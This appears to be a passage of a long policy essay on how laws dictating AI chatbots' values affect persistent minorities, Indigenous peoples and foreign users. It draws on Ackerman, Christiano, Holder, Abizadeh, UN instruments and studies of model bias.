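Suppose two groups each make up 12 percent of the population. One lives in close communities with their own churches, businesses and unions, and the other is scattered. Both would benefit from a lobby in Washington, but every member is tempted to let the others pay for it. In the close communities, giving money is part of belonging, and neighbours notice who doesn't give. Organisers can reach people cheaply through the churches, and members already know which ministers and lawyers would make good leaders. If the communities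 are also concentrated in a few places, their members may decide elections in 20 or 30 congressional districts. The scattered group, with 12 percent of the vote in each district, doesn't have a majority in any of them.

To explain why being recognisable is an advantage, Ackerman used the economist Albert Hirschman's idea that people complain less about a bad situation when they can easily avoid it. Black Americans can't avoid other people's views about race, so they have good reason to protest. A gay person in 1985 could often escape hostility by keeping quiet. Organisers of a gay rights group therefore had to persuade each possible member to come out and accept the consequences before the campaign could start.

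| | Insular | Diffuse |
|---|---|---|
| **Discrete** | Black Americans | Women |
| **Anonymous** | Gay people, to some extent | The poor |

Ackerman expected "anonymous and diffuse" groups to do worst in political bargaining, other things being equal. Minorities are supposed to lose most votes in a democracy, so he argued that a court correcting unfair bargaining should compare each group with one of the same size that faces no prejudice. If others bargained fairly, a group making up 12 percent of a constituency could expect to win quite often. Even with fair bargaining, Jehovah's Witnesses, whom he imagined as 0.5 percent, could expect much less, and a group of 0.01 percent could expect almost nothing.

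### What Ackerman's critics can say

Good organisation doesn't help a minority that nobody will deal with. Ackerman accepted this and described an extreme case. A member of Congress is 20 votes short on a bill that her district badly needs, and the only votes left belong to a bloc of 25 minority representatives. She lets the bill fail because her constituents would never forgive her for asking the bloc for support. Ackerman thought this would require exceptionally strong prejudice in many districts, since voters rarely follow legislative deals and politicians dislike making enemies.

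Guinier's polarised district suggests that much less prejudice can be enough, because a fairly small number of hostile voters can make it not worth seeking a minority's support. Both accounts may be right, because voters are more likely to notice a campaign promise than a trade between legislators.

Ackerman also expected minorities to keep a solid bloc of seats. He counted 21 Black members of the House of Representatives in 1984, up from two in the early 1950s. Since the *Callais* ruling in April, states have had much more freedom to break up districts where Black voters form a majority, so a group may now benefit less from being concentrated in one place.

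The history of gay rights fits his argument only in part, because it shows that a hidden group that starts out weak may not stay weak. Organisers did have to get people to come out first. But once many had, Americans of every region and class discovered that they had a gay relative or colleague, which won the movement sympathy that a secluded community can't easily get. Congress voted in 2010 to let gay people serve openly in the armed forces, and in 2022 to protect same-sex marriage.

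Ackerman also objected to the word "prejudice". Ely wanted judges to correct unfair procedures without imposing their own values, so those judges might define prejudice as dismissing a group's arguments without thinking. Ackerman imagined conservative lawyers lobbying Congress to undo *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 ruling against school segregation. He expected most members to dismiss the lawyers with a catchphrase. If judges would protect Black pupils from this treatment but not the lawyers, they must be relying on the view that segregation is wrong. This seems right, and it means that we can't tell whose defeats are unjust from any measure of bargaining power alone.

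The footnote also leaves out majorities that keep losing. Ackerman thought their case was easier than a minority's, since democracy is meant to serve the majority's basic interests. Karlan gives a current example in *The New Countermajoritarian Difficulty*: by 2040, 70 percent of Americans will live in the fifteen largest states, which elect only 30 of the 100 senators.

### The rulings on transgender people

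*Skrmetti* concerned a Tennessee law that bans treating minors with puberty blockers, hormones or surgery for gender dysphoria, the distress some people feel because their gender identity doesn't match their sex. The Court upheld the law six to three. The majority held that the law classified patients by age and by the purpose of the treatment, and therefore needed only a rational basis. Redburn (2025) points out in *Skrmetti Beyond Scrutiny* that the Court left open whether transgender people deserve closer protection as a group.

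Barrett would have said no, and Justices Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito agreed. She argued that nobody can identify transgender people at birth, that some later return to identifying with their birth sex, and that their identities vary too much for them to form a discrete group. She would also require a long history of discrimination by law, because private discrimination doesn't show that legislators have bad motives.

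Ackerman would draw nearly the opposite conclusion from the same facts, because a varied and often hidden group will find it harder to organise. Barrett's better argument is that if every law that classifies by transgender status needed a strong justification, courts would have to second-guess legislatures on medicine, restrooms and sport, and judges are not well suited to that.

On 30 June the following year, the Court held in *West Virginia v. B. P. J.* (2026) that states may limit girls' and women's school teams to "biological females". Twenty-seven states have such laws. Bomboy (2026) reports in *Supreme Court allows state laws regulating transgender athletes* that six justices joined the majority opinion by Brett Kavanaugh, while the other three would have sent the case back for more fact-finding. Kavanaugh reasoned that the laws classify by sex, and that safety and fair competition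 justify them. The Court again left open how closely courts should review laws that classify by transgender status.

Kavanaugh wrote that the same reasons would justify the laws even if they did discriminate against transgender athletes. In *The BPJ Majority Adopts the Bostock Dissenters' Methodology* (2026), law professor Michael Dorf argues that this is a mistake, because average differences between males and females don't show what advantage an athlete who has taken puberty blockers still has. Dorf thinks a court would need evidence on that question, and he allows that the evidence might favour the states.

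Kavanaugh contrasted the sports laws with a rule banning all transgender people from a mixed team, which he called "a distinct transgender classification". A similar distinction could matter for AI. A government that ordered its chatbots to refuse transgender users would be singling them out. If it instead ordered chatbots to define sex as biological in every answer, it could say the rule treated everyone alike, although transgender people would feel nearly all of its effects.

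### Four questions to ask about an AI value law

The American doctrine concerns when judges should distrust a law, not whether people must obey it. But it suggests a test of how exposed a group is to an AI value law.

A group's risk depends partly on whether the rule is about that group. Legislators may name the group, define it, or prescribe what chatbots say about its history, faith or health. The risk also depends on whether other people will bargain with the group, whether its members can organise, and how much they rely on AI for information or services. The footnote has no counterpart to this last factor. People with their own schools, doctors and newspapers can ignore a bad chatbot more easily than people who have nobody else to ask. Outsiders' reliance on AI matters too, because an employer or a nurse may know about a small community only from what a chatbot says.

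The answers can't be added up into a score of how much risk a group faces. A well-organised group may get a hostile rule repealed, and a rule may badly hurt a group it never mentions. Being at risk also doesn't prove that a group has a good complaint, since people who deny a documented genocide may also find no one to bargain with.

### Transgender people and the US order

Trump's purchasing order, which no legislature passed, is unusually direct about transgender people. Its preamble lists "transgenderism" among the ideas it calls "an existential threat to reliable AI", Michigan Public reported. It also cites a model that told a user not to misgender someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse.

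The binding principles don't mention transgender people, so their effect on this group depends largely on how officials read them. According to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025), the order defines truth-seeking partly in terms of historical accuracy and scientific inquiry. An official who thinks science settles what a woman is might treat a chatbot's use of a transgender woman's pronouns as a false statement, while another might see it as ordinary courtesy. A vendor that doesn't know which official will judge its model has a reason to make the model say as little as possible.

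Where transgender people live heavily affects whether others will bargain with them. NPR's *Supreme Court upholds bans on transgender athletes* (2026) reports that Trump's 2024 campaign ran attack ads on the subject more than 15,000 times. A party that expects to win votes this way has little reason to compromise. But Bomboy counts 21 states without restrictions on transgender athletes, so a transgender person who might lose every vote on these questions in Tennessee might win most of them in California.

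Transgender people make up about 1 percent of American adults, which makes it difficult for them to organise. Most grow up knowing no other transgender person in their family or town, and those who can keep their status private often have good reason to. National organisations and online communities make up for some of this.

Most members of persistent minorities probably depend little on the models that federal agencies buy. The exceptions are people who need those agencies, such as a veteran asking a government chatbot about health care. A teenager using a commercial chatbot at home would notice a difference only if the company gave everyone the federal version.

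Models have also treated transgender and gay people differently without any law requiring it. In *Sociodemographic Biases in Medical Decision Making by Large Language Models* (2025), Omar and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 emergency-room cases and varied only details such as the patient's race, income or gender identity. For some LGBT patients, the models recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often as the medical facts justified. Newer models may do better. A developer could defend correcting such an error as truth-seeking, but might worry that an agency would call the correction ideological.

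### Ethnic and language minorities in China and Russia

China's and Russia's rules have no democratic mandate, so minorities there can be exposed to AI value laws without having lost a fair vote on them.

Article 4 of China's measures requires providers to prevent discrimination based on ethnicity, belief and health, among other things, and bans content that promotes ethnic hatred. But it also bans inciting separatism and promoting extremism, terms the authorities use broadly. In 2014 a court sentenced the Uyghur economist Ilham Tohti to life in prison for separatism after he ran a website about relations between Uyghurs and Han Chinese. A cautious provider might therefore make its chatbot polite about Uyghurs but unwilling to discuss their grievances.

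Uyghurs and Tibetans have the close communities and regional concentration that Ackerman considered an advantage. His argument depends on the state letting such a group build its own institutions and bargain through elections. Where the police watch those institutions and no party competes for the group's votes, concentration may only make the group easier to control.

Chatbots' weakness in minority languages adds to the problem. *MiLiC-Eval* (2025), by Zhang, Tao and colleagues, tested language models in Tibetan, Uyghur, Kazakh and Mongolian. The models did poorly on tasks that depend on grammar and on languages written in more than one script, such as Mongolian. Pupils who get good answers only in Mandarin have another reason to stop using their own language, whatever values the chatbot expresses.

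Russia's list of traditional values includes historical memory and the unity of the country's peoples. Neither value is hostile to minorities, but the two can conflict. In 1944 Stalin's government deported the Chechens and the Crimean Tatars from their homelands, and a great many died. Examiners could treat a frank account of the deportations as historical memory or as a threat to unity. Tatar-inform quoted Zhuravsky, the presidential official, as wanting "nationally oriented" AI, but he didn't mention minority languages. If the examiners test models only in Russian, developers will gain nothing by making them work well in Tatar.

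The decree behind the list is far more explicit about sexuality, naming the promotion of "non-traditional sexual relations" as a threat to traditional values. In 2023 Russia's Supreme Court banned what it called the international LGBT movement as extremist, so gay Russians can't safely organise against a rule that is openly about them.

### Small religious groups

Jehovah's Witnesses have almost no bargaining power, partly because they choose not to vote or join political parties. In the United States they have relied on the courts instead. In 1940 the Supreme Court ruled eight to one that schools could expel Witness children who refused to salute the flag. Stone dissented and cited his own footnote. Three years later the Court reversed itself and held that officials may not force anyone to profess a belief. It relied on freedom of speech, which protects a person however few allies she has.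 This fits Ackerman's view that fair bargaining would do little for such a small group.

Suppose a freely elected parliament requires chatbots to label any advice against standard medical treatment as misinformation. The law doesn't mention religion, but it could affect Jehovah's Witnesses, who refuse blood transfusions. A Witness who asks a hospital's chatbot about surgery without a transfusion might get a warning instead of an answer. Parliament could fairly point out that some former members think the church's teaching causes deaths. It could still let chatbots tell adults about the alternatives and their risks.

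Jehovah's Witnesses are at risk mainly from what chatbots tell outsiders, such as a nurse who has never met a Witness and asks what they believe. Witnesses themselves don't need a chatbot to explain their faith, because they are well organised and publish their own material in more than a thousand languages. Tests of bias in AI usually cover only large religions, so errors about small ones can go unnoticed.

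The danger is greater where the state is openly hostile to a minority. Russia's Supreme Court banned the Jehovah's Witnesses' organisations as extremist in 2017. A Russian developer seeking official status for its model would take a risk by letting the model describe the Witnesses neutrally.

### People with stigmatised illnesses

People with HIV, schizophrenia or a drug addiction are close to Ackerman's idea of an anonymous and diffuse group. They live everywhere, support every party and often hide their illness from colleagues and even their families. Legislators may be willing to bargain with them but never hear from them.

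Apart from China's ban on health discrimination, the measures described here contain little about these people. Rules on other subjects put them at greater risk. For example, a parliament with curious teenagers in mind might vote by a large majority to make chatbots refuse to discuss how to take illegal drugs. A man with a heroin addiction who asks how to avoid an overdose would also be refused, and he may have asked a chatbot because he was too ashamed to ask a doctor.

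Some models have already shown prejudice against people with mental illnesses. In *Expressing Stigma and Inappropriate Responses Prevents LLMs from Safely Replacing Mental Health Providers* (2025), Moore and colleagues described people with various conditions to several models and asked, for example, how willing they would be to work closely with each person. The models showed more stigma towards alcohol dependence and schizophrenia than towards depression, and newer models did no better than older ones. A law requiring respectful answers might help, but only if it covered mental illness.

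Scattered patients can sometimes organise. In the late 1980s AIDS activists pushed the US Food and Drug Administration to give patients faster access to experimental drugs. Many of the activists belonged to gay communities that already had newspapers, meeting places and trusted leaders, as Ackerman's theory would predict. People who had caught HIV by injecting drugs had far fewer of these resources.

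Others may also protect a group that can't protect itself. Ackerman noted that weak groups sometimes benefit from deals that stronger ones make. For example, doctors' associations might persuade the parliament to exempt medical advice from its drug law. But patients would then depend on the doctors continuing to care about the exemption.

The drug law puts the man with the addiction at serious risk, but that doesn't make him part of a persistent minority. He may have voted for the winning party, and other people with addictions support different parties. On Christiano's account, the law still has authority over him. His complaint is that the parliament overlooked a danger to his life that it could have discovered before the vote by asking addiction clinics what their patients want to know.

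## Do Indigenous peoples have more than a minority's claim?

Christiano counts the Indigenous peoples of settler states such as Canada among the clearest persistent minorities of recent times. Colonists founded these states on land where other peoples already governed themselves. About 5 percent of Canadians and 4 percent of Australians are Indigenous. Indigenous peoples' victories can also be short-lived. Hobbs gives the example of Australia's Native Title Act of 1993, which offered Indigenous groups a narrow legal route to protect their traditional lands. Parliament cut those rights back five years later.

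Holder (2011), in *Democratic Authority From the Outside Looking In*, objects that this description leaves out how these peoples came to be outvoted. Canadian governments deliberately put them in that position. They restricted by law who counted as a member of an Indigenous community, took children from their families, and made it a crime in British Columbia to hold a potlatch, a feast at which coastal peoples gave away wealth and settled questions of rank. Holder therefore asks why settlers have a vote on these peoples' affairs at all.

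### The Saanich and their neighbours

Holder teaches at the University of Victoria, in the territory of the Saanich First Nations, Indigenous communities that governed their land long before Canada existed. If these communities were deciding where to allow new houses, Holder could point out that construction affects the whole region's economy and environment, including her own interests, and ask for an equal say. Christiano's theory seems to support her, because it gives people an equal say when their interests depend on one another.

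A Saanich resident could reply that this is true but isn't the Saanich's problem, because it was Canada that tied Holder's interests to Saanich decisions, by forcing the Saanich to share decisions they used to make alone. Holder sees two injustices in this, that outsiders gained a vote they had no right to and that they then used it to outvote the people who should have been in charge.

Many settlers have done nothing wrong, and Holder considers someone who hasn't even benefited from the wrong done to Indigenous peoples. She asks why the people who were wronged should also bear the burden, and suggests that the innocent bystander could be the unlucky one instead. This argument is persuasive if the bystander merely loses a vote on housing, but less so if the decision puts the bystander's life at risk.

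Holder's argument could release more people from a law than Christiano's. On the narrower reading of Christiano, only the persistent minority is free of the duty to obey. Holder suggests that a settler's duty to support her own country's democratic decisions also ends when those decisions override another society's right to govern itself. This would matter for a law on AI values because such a law mostly binds companies. A settler who works for a chatbot developer might have no duty to apply a rule that Canada had no right to make for the Saanich.

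### Christiano's reply

Christiano concedes that conquest violates public equality, because it openly treats people as inferiors. He also concedes that the same principle condemns a present-day arrangement in which settlers' decisions deeply affect Indigenous people but Indigenous people's decisions hardly affect settlers. He accepts that one state can contain several common worlds, as empires did, but he thinks modern states usually draw nearly everyone into the same courts, schools and infrastructure. Even if the Saanich and the settlers did live in separate common worlds, they would still have to settle some matters together through fair negotiation.

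He offers Indigenous peoples the same remedies as any persistent minority, partial autonomy or strong rights of consultation, and notes that international law proposes much the same for them. He admits that his theory doesn't explain how to remedy past wrongs. He thinks it is more important to treat people justly now, and points out that the United States once treated migrants from Southern and Eastern Europe very badly. Few people demand redress for that today, because these groups are now treated reasonably fairly.

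The comparison with migrants is weak. Italians who moved to New York didn't lose a government of their own there, so equal citizenship gave them most of what they could ask for. The Saanich did lose their own government, and equal citizenship allows other Canadians to outvote them.

Consultation also has a practical drawback as a remedy for losing votes, because the majority may have to vote for it. In 2023 about 60 percent of Australian voters rejected a constitutional amendment to create the Voice, an Indigenous body that would have advised parliament and the government. If Australia owes consultation to peoples who governed themselves before the country existed, the referendum didn't remove that obligation, but it did make it harder to enforce.

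### Fair treatment, jurisdiction and consent

An Indigenous people can make three separate claims against a national AI value law. One is a claim to fair treatment as a minority, which rests on how often the people loses votes. Parliament could meet this claim by giving the people real influence, such as a share of the decisions on the board that writes approved answers for chatbots. The claim would weaken if the people began to win more votes on other subjects.

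A claim to jurisdiction that predates the state doesn't depend on how often a people wins or loses votes. If the Saanich won half of all votes in Ottawa, they could still object that Ottawa was deciding matters that were theirs to decide. To respect this claim, an AI value law would have to leave out some questions, such as what a chatbot in a Saanich school teaches about Saanich law, though Saanich jurisdiction wouldn't extend to everything a chatbot says in Toronto.

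A right to consent applies to particular measures. The state may propose a rule, but it must seek the agreement of the people affected before adopting it. This is useful when both sides have a stake or dispute who has jurisdiction. For an AI value law, officials would have to show the people the draft test questions and answers, in a language its members understand, and give them time to decide. Officials would also have to seek agreement again whenever they changed the test in a way that affected the people.

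A community of recent migrants that loses every vote can claim fair treatment, but it normally has no earlier jurisdiction to point to.

### What international law requires

The United Nations (2007) supported all three claims in its Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples. Article 3 recognises a right to self-determination, which includes freely choosing a political status. Article 4 adds self-government in internal and local affairs. Under article 19, states must consult Indigenous peoples through their own representative institutions to obtain their "free, prior and informed consent" before adopting laws or administrative measures that may affect them. Article 31 gives them the right to control their cultural heritage, traditional knowledge and oral traditions. They also keep their votes, because article 5 protects their right to take part in the politics of the state.

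The Declaration doesn't bind states as a treaty does. The Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, a UN advisory body, argues in *Free, prior and informed consent* (2018) that the Declaration applies general human rights to Indigenous peoples' circumstances and creates no new rights. Some of those general rights are in binding treaties. A country can also give the Declaration legal force at home. Canada passed an act in 2021 that requires the federal government to make its laws consistent with the Declaration.

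Convention 169, a 1989 treaty of the International Labour Organization, a UN agency, requires countries that ratify it to consult Indigenous peoples about laws that may affect them directly, with the aim of reaching agreement or consent. About two dozen countries have ratified it, including Norway and Mexico. Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States have not.

Neither text mentions AI, so the main legal question is whether a particular law on AI values affects Indigenous peoples in the relevant sense. The Expert Mechanism says a law that applies to everyone can qualify if it affects Indigenous peoples differently from others. The assessment starts from Indigenous peoples' own view of those effects, and their consent is required if the matter is fundamentally important to their rights, survival, dignity or well-being. By this test, a rule on what chatbots say about how settlers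 acquired the land would probably need their consent, but a ban on explaining how to make nerve agents normally would not.

### Does a right to consent amount to a veto?

Article 10 of the Declaration forbids relocating a people without its consent, whereas article 19 requires states to consult "in order to obtain" consent. A government can read article 19 as a duty to seek consent, which it could fulfil without getting it. Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States voted against the Declaration in 2007, partly because they feared that the articles on consent would create a veto. All four later endorsed it.

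The Expert Mechanism thinks arguing about vetoes mostly undermines the idea of consent. A people may refuse consent because a proposal is against its interests, or withhold it temporarily because it had too little information. A government that goes ahead anyway enters a "legal grey area" and may have to defend itself in court. It must then show that the measure is necessary and proportionate.

Canada's Supreme Court set similar conditions in a 2014 case about the Tsilhqot'in Nation's land in British Columbia. A government may override a refusal only if it has consulted properly, pursues a compelling public purpose and doesn't substantially deprive future generations of the land's benefits. An Indigenous people therefore has more than a right to be heard, since the government must justify itself to a judge, but it has no veto if the judge sides with the government. The case was about land,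 and a court might demand less of a government that wanted to regulate chatbots.

Indigenous peoples may also weaken their position by taking part. In the Sara case, Norway's Supreme Court cited the participation of the Sámi Parliament, the elected body of Norway's Sámi people, to support its ruling, even though the parliament hadn't consented. The Expert Mechanism worries that such rulings will discourage participation. A ministry responsible for AI could similarly put one Indigenous expert on a committee and present the result as agreed.

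A strict veto would be harder to apply to chatbots than to mines. A mine affects the peoples who live near it, but one set of approved answers can affect every people in the country. Mexico recognises 69 Indigenous peoples. If each had a 95 percent chance of accepting a national text, independently of the others, the chance that all 69 would accept it would be about 3 percent (0.95⁶⁹). Parliament could avoid this problem by asking each people to approve only the answers about itself. A refusal would then block only those answers.

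### Who controls what a model learns?

So far, Indigenous organisations have focused more on the data behind chatbots' answers than on laws about those answers. The Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples' *Right of Indigenous Peoples to data* (2025) defines Indigenous data sovereignty as the right to own, control, access and possess data that come from Indigenous peoples or concern their members, knowledge, customs or territories. It extends this right to AI models that use such data.

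A dataset can contain a value judgment even if nobody intended one. When India digitised its land records, the system didn't allow for the collective ownership that Adivasi (Indigenous) communities practised, and some lost their land as a result. A chatbot that learned from those records might describe the land as private property without mentioning any dispute.

The best-known standards are the voluntary CARE Principles, which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance released in 2019. CARE stands for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. In New Zealand, Māori experts designed a more detailed model for the whole public service, but the Expert Mechanism reports that government agencies have made only limited use of it.

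Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcasting charity, is an example of community control over data. It collects recordings of spoken Māori and has built language tools that other Indigenous radio stations can use with their own material. According to a United Nations transcript of a July 2026 panel on AI, the community governs the licence for the data, and the licence forbids using the data for surveillance or discrimination.

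But a licence doesn't cover material that other people already hold. The Asia Indigenous Peoples Caucus, in *EMRIP19* (2026), told the same panel that others were already scraping Indigenous languages, oral histories and faces without consent. It also complained that much of the information about Indigenous peoples came from outsiders and reflected colonial views. If a people withholds its own accounts, models will learn about it from those outsiders, but if it releases them, it may lose control of them. Even full control of the data wouldn't let a people determine a model's answers, because developers also decide which answers to reward.

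### Have governments asked Indigenous peoples about AI?

Governments had a chance at the July panel to describe what they had done. Canada's delegate announced a new national strategy, AI for All, which will guide future legislation, and promised that Canada "will work with Indigenous peoples" on AI tools. Australia's representative called for Indigenous peoples to be decision makers and for policies to be designed jointly with them. New Zealand's delegate talked about Māori businesses and economic growth.

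None of the three said that their government had consulted Indigenous representative bodies before adopting its AI policy. A short speech can leave things out, so this doesn't prove that nobody asked them. But article 19 calls for consultation before a measure is adopted, and a promise to cooperate afterwards doesn't meet that standard. (AI for All is a government strategy, and the transcript contains no sign that it sets rules on what chatbots may say, so it isn't an AI value law.)

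Mexico's plans were more specific. Its delegate said the government would consult 16,728 communities on a draft Indigenous rights law, which includes access to AI training. Their influence will depend on how much of the draft they can still change.

UN bodies have asked for more. The Permanent Forum on Indigenous Issues, another advisory body, urged governments in 2026 to include a section on Indigenous peoples in every AI framework. In September the United Nations (2026) published a call for AI policies to treat Indigenous data sovereignty as a legal requirement, and for institutions to ask who has the power to say no. These recommendations aren't binding. Noelani Arista, a Hawaiian historian, told the July panel that neither Canada nor the United States had a central legal framework for Indigenous data sovereignty, and that voluntary standards were filling the gap.

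### A law on sacred knowledge and colonial history

Suppose a majority in Canada's parliament votes to require public chatbots to answer questions about religion and history fully, and to test them against reference answers from a national board. One coastal people has a ceremony that only certain families may know. An anthropologist wrote it down in 1900, and the book is now online, so a chatbot could describe the whole ceremony. A chatbot that declined would fail the test.

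If the people could claim only fair treatment as a minority, the board would have to hear their objection but might then publish the ceremony anyway. Jurisdiction and consent both support an exemption. The knowledge belonged to the people before Canada existed, and article 31 of the United Nations Declaration protects their control over it. Outsiders would lose little if chatbots told them only that the people keep the ceremony private. The same reasoning applies to the locations of sacred sites. Mongabay's *AI is a double-edged sword for Indigenous stewardship, say U.N. experts* (2026) reports that mapping tools can expose these sites if nobody consults the people first.

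The exemption would need limits. Scholars could still read the book, and a chatbot shouldn't hide evidence of a crime just because the crime took place during a ceremony. Article 34 of the Declaration requires Indigenous customs to respect international human rights standards.

Colonial history is different because it is also the settlers' history. Canada's residential schools took Indigenous children from their families and tried to make them give up their languages and customs. The survivors' peoples have an obvious claim to help decide how chatbots describe the schools, and under article 15 public information should appropriately reflect their histories. But other Canadians also need to know what their own government did. The number of children who died in the schools is a matter of evidence, so neither parliament nor an Indigenous government should be able to change the number a chatbot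 gives by withholding consent.

Official records can't settle everything either. At the July panel, a federation representing the Khmer Krom of the Mekong Delta warned that AI trained on Vietnamese government records could present as fact the state's denial that the Khmer Krom are Indigenous. Vietnam isn't a democracy, but an elected parliament's board could make the same mistake. The Canadian board could reduce the risk by requiring chatbots to describe the evidence, include the affected people's account and mention any serious conflict between the two.

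Suppose the board spends a year consulting the coastal people and rewrites half of the history answers at the people's request, but parliament still requires chatbots to describe the ceremony. If the people also has enough influence over other laws, Christiano's argument about persistent minorities wouldn't release it from the duty to obey this one. On Holder's argument, the people would still have no duty to obey, because parliament had no right to decide what happens to the ceremony.

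## What are foreign users owed, who can never vote on these laws?

Members of a persistent minority can vote but never win, and Christiano thinks this can release them from a duty to obey. A teacher in Kenya who prepares lessons with an American chatbot can't vote in American elections and never had a general duty to obey American law. She may also be on the winning side in most Kenyan elections. Her complaint is that people she can't vote out may help decide what her pupils learn from the chatbot about God, marriage or the colonial past.

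Foreign users also have too little in common to form a losing bloc. A law that made chatbots describe same-sex marriage as wrong would please many people in Kenya and anger many in Sweden, but neither group would have had a say in it.

### How many users live abroad?

Nearly 90 percent of users of ChatGPT, the best-known American chatbot, are outside the US and Canada, according to an estimate by the research firm Sensor Tower cited in Muppidi's *OpenAI’s International Conundrum*. ChatGPT had almost 900 million weekly users at the time, so that would be roughly 800 million people. OpenAI has since passed one billion active users, according to CTV News' *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*.

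An OpenAI executive said in November that India had more weekly ChatGPT users than any other country, and that the number had doubled since January (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Executive Says India Is ChatGPT’s Largest Market by Weekly Users*, 2026). The article gives no total. *ChatGPT Users Are Now Mostly Non-English* (Southern, 2026) reports that most people on consumer plans now use languages other than English, with the fastest growth in Africa and Asia.

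Foreign users of Chinese models are harder to count because many of these models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them without telling the developer. Researchers at MIT and Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, found that Chinese models made up about 17 percent of downloads there in the year to August 2025, slightly more than American ones. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, reported that Chinese open-weight models handled about 13 percent of its traffic on average over a similar period, and nearly 30 percent in some weeks. Both figures mostly reflect what software developers choose. Someone who talks to a shop's customer service bot may not know that it runs on a Chinese model.

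Microsoft estimated in January 2026 that the Chinese company DeepSeek had 56 percent of the chatbot market in Belarus, 49 percent in Cuba and 43 percent in Russia. Microsoft competes with DeepSeek, but the pattern is plausible because American companies either restrict their chatbots in these countries or don't offer them there.

### Do home-country rules affect models abroad?

China's measures don't cover services abroad, so a developer could in principle remove the restrictions from the models it releases there, but experiments suggest that developers often don't.

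The political scientists Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu asked four Chinese models and five from elsewhere 145 questions about Chinese politics. DeepSeek's model refused 36 percent of them and Baidu's Ernie Bot refused 32 percent, while OpenAI's and Meta's models refused fewer than 3 percent. The Chinese models also gave shorter and less accurate answers. Part of the cause may be that Chinese text on the internet is already censored before any model is trained on it. But the gap remained when Pan and Xu asked in English, so the training text is probably not the whole explanation.

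In 2025, the American security company CrowdStrike found an effect less obvious than a refusal when it ran the downloadable version of DeepSeek-R1 on its own machines, without the filters in DeepSeek's app. The model wrote code with serious security flaws in 19 percent of ordinary tests. When the request mentioned that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the rate rose to 27 percent. The model also refused 45 percent of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans. CrowdStrike didn't think anyone had deliberately trained the model to write bad code for Tibetans. It suspected that the flaws were a side effect of training the model to follow the official line. If so, a value rule can cause unintended harm to foreign users that they can't easily notice.

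These experiments show that a model can carry political restrictions to places where the rule behind them has no legal force. They don't show a majority imposing its values on foreigners, because no electorate approved China's measures, but a democratic parliament's rule could spread in the same way.

The effect of Trump's purchasing order, which no legislature passed, on users abroad is harder to test because American models already reflected American values before he signed it. In 2024, Yan Tao and colleagues compared five OpenAI models with surveys from 107 countries and found that the models' answers were closest to those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Finding such values in an American chatbot in Nairobi therefore wouldn't show that the order had put them there. A good test would ask a vendor's model the same questions from abroad before and after the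 vendor accepted the federal terms, and would include a company that sells nothing to the government for comparison.

The evidence on European rules is indirect and mixed. When the European Union's data protection law took effect in 2018, Microsoft extended the law's main rights to its customers worldwide. But in 2024 Meta withheld some of its new open-weight models from Europe, citing uncertainty about European regulation. Neither case involved rules about how AI systems answer political or moral questions. Companies may be more reluctant to apply such rules worldwide, because the answers can offend customers elsewhere.

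### Everyone affected, or everyone under the law?

Democracies normally let citizens vote and exclude nearly everyone else. Philosophers who ask whether this is right have proposed two main rules for who should have a say. The all-affected principle includes everyone whose interests a decision affects, while the all-subjected principle includes everyone subject to a government's laws or coercion.

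The philosopher Robert Goodin argues in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) that the first principle has to include everyone whom a decision might possibly affect. Suppose Congress is considering whether to make all chatbots describe contraception in a certain way. The bill will affect millions of Kenyans, but only if it passes. So we can't find out who is actually affected until after the vote, when it is too late to decide who should take part. Congress also chooses which bills to consider, and it could consider almost anything, so on this reasoning nearly everyone in the world should have a vote on nearly everything.

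Goodin's *Proximity Principle, Adieu* explains why this sounds so strange. People once dealt far more with their neighbours than with anyone else, so giving votes to people who lived close together was a good substitute for giving them to those with a stake. He thinks distance is no longer a good guide to who has a stake. The Kenyan teacher's dependence on engineers in San Francisco is a good example.

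Giving everyone in the world an equal vote might also put her in a persistent minority. Kenyans are about 0.7 percent of the world's population, so they could be outvoted even on what chatbots say about Kenyan marriage customs.

Some defenders of the principle, such as Angell and Huseby (2020) in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, argue that the more a decision affects someone, the more her vote on it should count. This would give Kenyans more say over a rule about Kenyan customs, but it could also let foreigners outvote Americans on American rules. If about 800 million foreigners use ChatGPT and all 340 million Americans get a full vote, the foreigners would have most of the voting weight once their average stake passed 43 percent of an American's. Nobody knows how to measure such stakes, and each side would have a reason to exaggerate its own.

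The all-subjected principle looks more manageable. Abizadeh (2008), in *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion*, uses a version of it to argue that a state has no right to decide alone who can cross its borders. He argues that coercion always threatens people's autonomy, their control over their own lives, because it subjects one person to another's will, even if it leaves her with good options. This is why democrats believe that a state must justify its coercion to the people it coerces. A border guard coerces the foreigner he turns back just as much as a police officer coerces a citizen, so the state owes foreigners a justification too.

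Abizadeh thinks people must be able to take part, as free equals, in making the rules that coerce them. It isn't enough for officials to consider foreigners' interests, since an enlightened dictator could do that for his subjects. A Congress that carefully considered Kenyans' interests before each vote but never let them speak would fail this test. Its attitude to them would resemble a kind majority's attitude to a pure persistent minority.

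Abizadeh argues that democracy has no natural boundary. He rejects the objection that democracy needs a particular people, which foreigners aren't part of. A people can't settle its own membership by voting, he says, because somebody would first have to decide who may take part in that vote, and then who may take part in deciding that. He accepts that states may still run their own affairs, partly because an individual's influence shrinks as the electorate grows, but he thinks their right to decide alone needs a justification that foreigners have had a chance to contest.

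### Which describes the foreign user?

Suppose an American company changes its chatbot to win a federal contract and gives everyone the new version. This affects the Kenyan teacher, at least if she relies on the chatbot. But the United States does not seem to have coerced her. The government has told a company what it is willing to buy. No official threatens the teacher with a fine or stops her from using another chatbot, whereas the migrant in Abizadeh's example faces a guard.

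An actual law might come closer to coercing a foreign user, because it would threaten the company with penalties and so remove an option from her. Even then, *Democratic Legitimacy and Coercively Enforced Borders*, a reply to Abizadeh, gives a reason to doubt that she could claim a vote. The paper, which is about migrants rather than software, argues that coercion needs democratic approval only from people who are subject to it involuntarily and indefinitely. A user who can switch to another model tomorrow meets neither condition. Her case would be stronger if only one chatbot worked well in her language, or if her school required her to use it.

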